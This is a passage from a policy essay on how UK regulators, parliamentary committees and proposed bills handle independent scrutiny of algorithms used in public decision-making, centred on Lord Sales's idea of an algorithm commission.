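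Sales gave three reasons for the limit when he discussed *R (A)* in November 2025. A test of "systemic" unfairness gives judges no standard for how much risk is too much. It would draw them into running administrative systems, which is the government's job. And it might require them to carry out a statistical exercise for which they are poorly equipped. He attached his footnote on the commission to this last point, suggesting that courts could instead refer cases with possible systemic faults to an algorithm commission, which would have the expertise to examine the code.

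Referral to the commission, one half of the two-way procedure Lord Sales outlined in 2019, answers the statistical objection well, because the commission could run the tests that a judge cannot. In some cases its findings might even supply the "material and identifiable number" that *R (A)* requires. Referral would also keep judges out of the department's daily work, provided that the commission only reported and left the department to decide on repairs. But unless Parliament fixed an acceptable level of error, the court could receive an exact figure from the commission and still have no legal standard for deciding whether the risk was too high.

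## Have UK regulators and lawmakers moved towards such a body?

The UK has no algorithm commission, but several public bodies do part of the work Sales proposed for one. Regulators can demand information about many automated systems and order changes to some of them. The AI Security Institute employs the kind of technical staff he wanted, but it has no legal powers. It tests the most advanced AI models, not the software that government departments use to decide claims.

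### What existing bodies can do

| Body or measure | Compel access? | Examine before use? | Publish findings? | Stop deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office | Yes, for personal data | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, if the data use is unlawful |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Yes, in formal inquiries and investigations | Not routinely | Yes | Only through a court |
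| Sector regulators | Usually | Varies by sector | Usually | Often, within their sector |
| Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | No | No | Departments publish their own accounts | No |
| AI Security Institute | No | Yes, if the developer agrees | Yes | No |

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has the powers closest to those a commission would need. It can demand documents, inspect systems, impose fines and order an organisation to stop using people's data unlawfully. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using facial recognition to record staff attendance. By then the company had scanned more than 2,000 employees.

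The ICO sometimes sees a system earlier. An organisation planning a high-risk use of personal data must write an impact assessment and consult the ICO if it cannot reduce the risk. But the organisation decides for itself whether it has reduced the risk enough, so a police force that wrongly concludes its system respects privacy, as South Wales Police did, has no reason to consult the ICO.

The ICO's powers are also limited to personal data. A program that predicts burglaries street by street from crime totals might fall outside them, even if it leads police to send far more officers to poor neighbourhoods. Since 2022 the ICO has generally reprimanded public bodies instead of fining them, because a fine takes money from the services they provide.

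Parliament has recently loosened the data protection rules on automated decisions. Under the old rules, an organisation could make a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement only if a contract required it, the law authorised it or the person explicitly consented. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows such decisions more generally, with tighter limits where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. (The same Act replaces the commissioner with a board-run Information Commission.)

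These safeguards help people who have received a decision. They may not apply to the invented fraud model, which only flags claims for a caseworker to review. If the caseworker gives the claim real thought, a human has made the decision and the safeguards don't apply. They should apply if the caseworker just accepts the flag, but the claimant would have trouble proving that this happened. MPs raised this rubber-stamping problem in 2018, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights was still asking for clearer law on it in 2026.

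The Equality and Human Rights Commission could also examine the model by assessing whether the department had complied with the public sector equality duty. It can demand documents for that assessment and investigate organisations it suspects of discrimination. It also supports individual cases, including that of Pa Edrissa Manjang, an Uber Eats courier who lost access to his work after failed facial recognition checks and reached a settlement in 2024. But it has to deal with every kind of discrimination in Britain, and nobody has to show it an algorithm before using one.

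Sector regulators vary more. Higher-risk medical software must pass an independent assessment before a company can sell it, and the medicines regulator can take unsafe products off the market. This is the closest UK law comes to the approval Sales suggested in 2023. But this is an exception. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks.

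The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template public bodies use to publish descriptions of the algorithms they use. Government policy, not statute, has required central government departments to complete these records since 2024. A claimant can learn from a record that a tool exists, which is often the hardest thing to find out. But the department writes the record itself, and nobody independent has to check it against the software.

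The AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has the technical expertise that the regulators lack. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, the minister for AI said the institute had more than 100 technical specialists (Narayan, 2026). They test powerful models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before release, and were testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October. Their access to these models is precarious, as ministers had spent the weeks before the statement in talks with the companies and the US government to keep it.

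If a department bought the invented fraud model today, it would write a data protection assessment, which it need not publish, consider its equality duty and fill in a transparency record. The ICO or the equality regulator might investigate later if someone complained. The AI Security Institute would not examine the model, because a model that scores benefit claims cannot help anyone build a weapon or break into a network. Nobody outside the department would have to check for the gap between ethnic groups before the model went live.

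### Proposals and replies, 2018 to 2025

Parliamentary committees were asking for expert oversight before Sales gave his lecture. In its May 2018 report *Algorithms in decision-making*, the Commons Science and Technology Committee hoped that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body the government was then setting up, would provide it. The MPs wanted the Centre to work out which of several tools, including audits and certification, would best control bias, and to review with the ICO how well each sector regulator was overseeing algorithms. They also asked the government to publish a list of the algorithms with significant effects that central government was using or planning to use.

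The government intended to give the Centre a basis in statute but never did. The MPs had wanted the Centre to report to Parliament every year once it had that basis. In 2024 ministers renamed the Centre, by then part of the science department, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. Ministers can abolish an adviser that exists only by their choice, which is a good reason for Parliament to create any successor by law.

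The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the Prime Minister on ethical standards, considered the question three months after Sales's lecture. The Committee concluded in its February 2020 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards*, that the UK did not need a new AI regulator. It thought that every existing regulator would have to adapt to AI, and that the Centre should help by identifying gaps and advising them. This role was close to that of the adviser Sales described, but the Centre would mainly have advised regulators, and its staff would not have examined code for the courts or the public.

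In March 2022 the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee went further, though only for policing and criminal justice. It had counted more than 30 public bodies, initiatives and programmes involved in governing new technology in those fields. It called for a single national body to set scientific standards and certify products, with police forces free to choose among the certified ones. It also wanted a compulsory register of the algorithms in use. The government declined, arguing that existing law and oversight were adequate. These proposals resemble Sales's, but that does not show he influenced them, and the 2018 report came before his lecture.

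In a March 2023 white paper, ministers proposed that existing regulators apply five broad principles, such as fairness and transparency, within their own fields, with no new statute or regulator. In Singapore in 2025, Sales described this approach as "soft law" and noted that Canada and Singapore had made the same choice. He also cited a 2024 National Audit Office survey in which 70% of government bodies said they were piloting or planning to use AI. The system therefore depended on regulators keeping up with many new tools, most of which no regulator would see before launch.

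Two peers tried to change this with private members' bills, which seldom become law without government support. Lord Holmes, a Conservative, proposed an AI Authority that would coordinate the regulators and look for gaps between them. His bill passed the Lords in May 2024 but fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election. He reintroduced it in 2025.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, concentrated on the public sector. His Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill, which the Lords debated in December 2024, would have made public bodies assess an algorithm's likely effects before deploying it and publish a record of the algorithm. It would also have barred them from using systems they could not properly assess or monitor because of a supplier's contract terms or intellectual property. This would have addressed the problem of secretive suppliers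 without creating a commission, because suppliers that wanted the government's business would have had to open their products to inspection.

However, the bill left the assessment to the department, so it would not have addressed Sales's doubt that departments have the necessary skill, or the problem that they have an interest in a favourable answer. The government did not support the bill. Ministers relied instead on the transparency standard and the data protection changes then before Parliament. The session ended in 2026 without either peer's bill becoming law.

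The Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025), which includes a project on automated decisions by public bodies, may be the most promising development for Sales's original concern. The Commission is the independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales. Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects* quotes the Commission's view that a legal framework for these decisions could be "the most significant current challenge in public law".

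The Law Commission's reasons are close to those Sales gives. SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform* reports that the Commission considers judicial review poorly suited to examining automated decisions, because public law developed to hold human officials to account. The law is also unsettled on whether a public body may use an automated system to carry out a given statutory function. In its project, the Commission is considering whether new legislation is needed, and it could eventually propose a body to examine systems. But it usually consults for a year or more before making recommendations, which governments do not have to accept.

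### What changed in 2026

In 2024, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. A consultation on the bill was then delayed, and one witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that they expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with systems already in use. The government had described the bill's subject as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

In September 2026 the Joint Committee asked for something much wider, an AI Bill that bans some uses, requires prior approval for others that pose a high risk to human rights, and places few requirements on low-risk systems. A single independent statutory body would monitor harms, receive people's concerns, write codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. This body is close to the regulator Sales imagined, and prior approval would give it some of the power of his quasi-constitutional court.

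It is also the committee that he chose in 2019 as a model for his commission. The weakness of that model is that the Joint Committee can investigate and report, but cannot make ministers act. This weakness showed when the deadline for the government's reply passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Ministers might treat a purely advisory commission the same way, particularly if its report was unwelcome.

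Ministers have not ruled out legislation. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

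Most of what it has announced since then concerns security. The October statement promised plans for responding to incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm, and possible changes to a cyber security bill before Parliament. Meanwhile, the AI Security Institute has had to keep the goodwill of the companies it tests while others demand that the state regulate those companies. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, called this a "delicate path".

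Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined that position in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The committee praised the Institute but pointed out that the Institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the Institute will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act if the Institute and the company disagree about a model's safety. The committee listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to access models, verify companies' safety claims independently and halt deployment.

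The first gap on its list is the lack of a definition of acceptable harm. Without one, courts would also struggle to judge a commission's error rates. The committee says the government should take expert advice, decide which risks society accepts and answer to Parliament for the decision. That seems right for fraud checks as well as for frontier models. It would also give a commission of technicians a clearer job, measuring a system against a limit that elected politicians had set.

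On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs four principles for an international agreement on AI. One was that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which he added that these experts might work inside the AI companies. Byrne replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its work.

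In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced a new Cabinet committee on AI and £500 million for purposes that include testing frontier models and strengthening cyber defences. It asked companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help with evaluations. It did not announce a domestic AI bill or a new regulator. In early December 2026, the UK had more technical expertise inside government than Sales could have expected in 2019, but almost all of it was devoted to the dangers of frontier AI rather than the everyday decisions that had worried him.

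### One new body or many existing ones?

The best argument for relying on existing regulators is that an error rate is hard to interpret without knowledge of the field. Software that misses one tumour in twenty has the same sensitivity as software that misses one fraud in twenty, but people would not treat the two failures alike. A medical regulator knows how doctors use a scan and what other checks the patient will have. A general inspector of algorithms would have to learn this for each field or ask the existing regulator.

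Existing regulators can also revise their guidance more quickly than Parliament can amend an Act. A new body would give companies another authority to satisfy. A bank that scores loan applicants already answers to the Financial Conduct Authority for its treatment of customers and to the ICO for its use of their data. If an AI regulator also examined the scoring model, the three might disagree, and the law would have to specify whose view prevailed.

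However, the present arrangement leaves people unsure where to complain. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, a report of a hearing in February 2026, reported that at least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI but none is dedicated to it. Someone rejected by recruitment software might have a data protection complaint, a discrimination complaint or both, and may not know that software was involved. The Joint Committee also found that developers can pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems. A regulator that supervises only the users in its own sector can do little to prevent this.

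Regulators' expertise is also limited. At the February hearing, the ICO, the equality regulator and Ofcom, the communications regulator, discussed whether they had the means to deal with AI, and lack of money emerged as the greatest obstacle. This is not conclusive, since regulators can be expected to ask for more money. But the £10 million that the government set aside in 2024 to build up regulators' AI skills would have come to only about £770,000 each if split equally among 13 of them. That might pay for a small team at each regulator for a few years, but it would not give all 13 a team able to catch a supplier that falsifies its answers.

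A new regulator would not automatically solve this, since it would recruit from the same small pool of engineers as the AI companies and the other regulators. A shared technical service might be cheaper. It would test systems at the request of any regulator, court or department and leave the legal decision to them. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which the ICO, Ofcom and the competition and financial regulators coordinate, is a modest precedent, although it has no powers of its own. A shared service would leave sector knowledge with the existing regulators. It would closely resemble the adviser in Sales's 2019 outline and would also need a legal right of access.

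Government engineers have recently done something comparable with security flaws. According to Narayan, two pilot programmes used AI to search 548 collections of code in 18 departments, and found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities. So departments can open their code to central experts when ministers want them to, and AI has made reviewing that code much easier than it was in 2019. Unfairness is harder to search for because engineers broadly agree on what counts as a security hole, but there is no such agreement on what counts as an unfair gap between two groups. A search like this would also miss a supplier's model if the department had never received a copy.

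The new body's coverage would also depend on how Parliament defined its subject. The Joint Committee proposes a regulator of AI. The universal credit and robo-debt systems did ordinary arithmetic, and a statute confined to AI might cover neither. The Law Commission's project covers all kinds of algorithmic processes, as Lord Clement-Jones's bill did. The Public Law Project's *public law litigation in the automated state* uses a similarly broad test for the charity's own register, which had recorded 55 algorithmic tools in government decision-making by 2025. A body set up in response to alarm about frontier models could easily be given a remit that excluded many of those tools.
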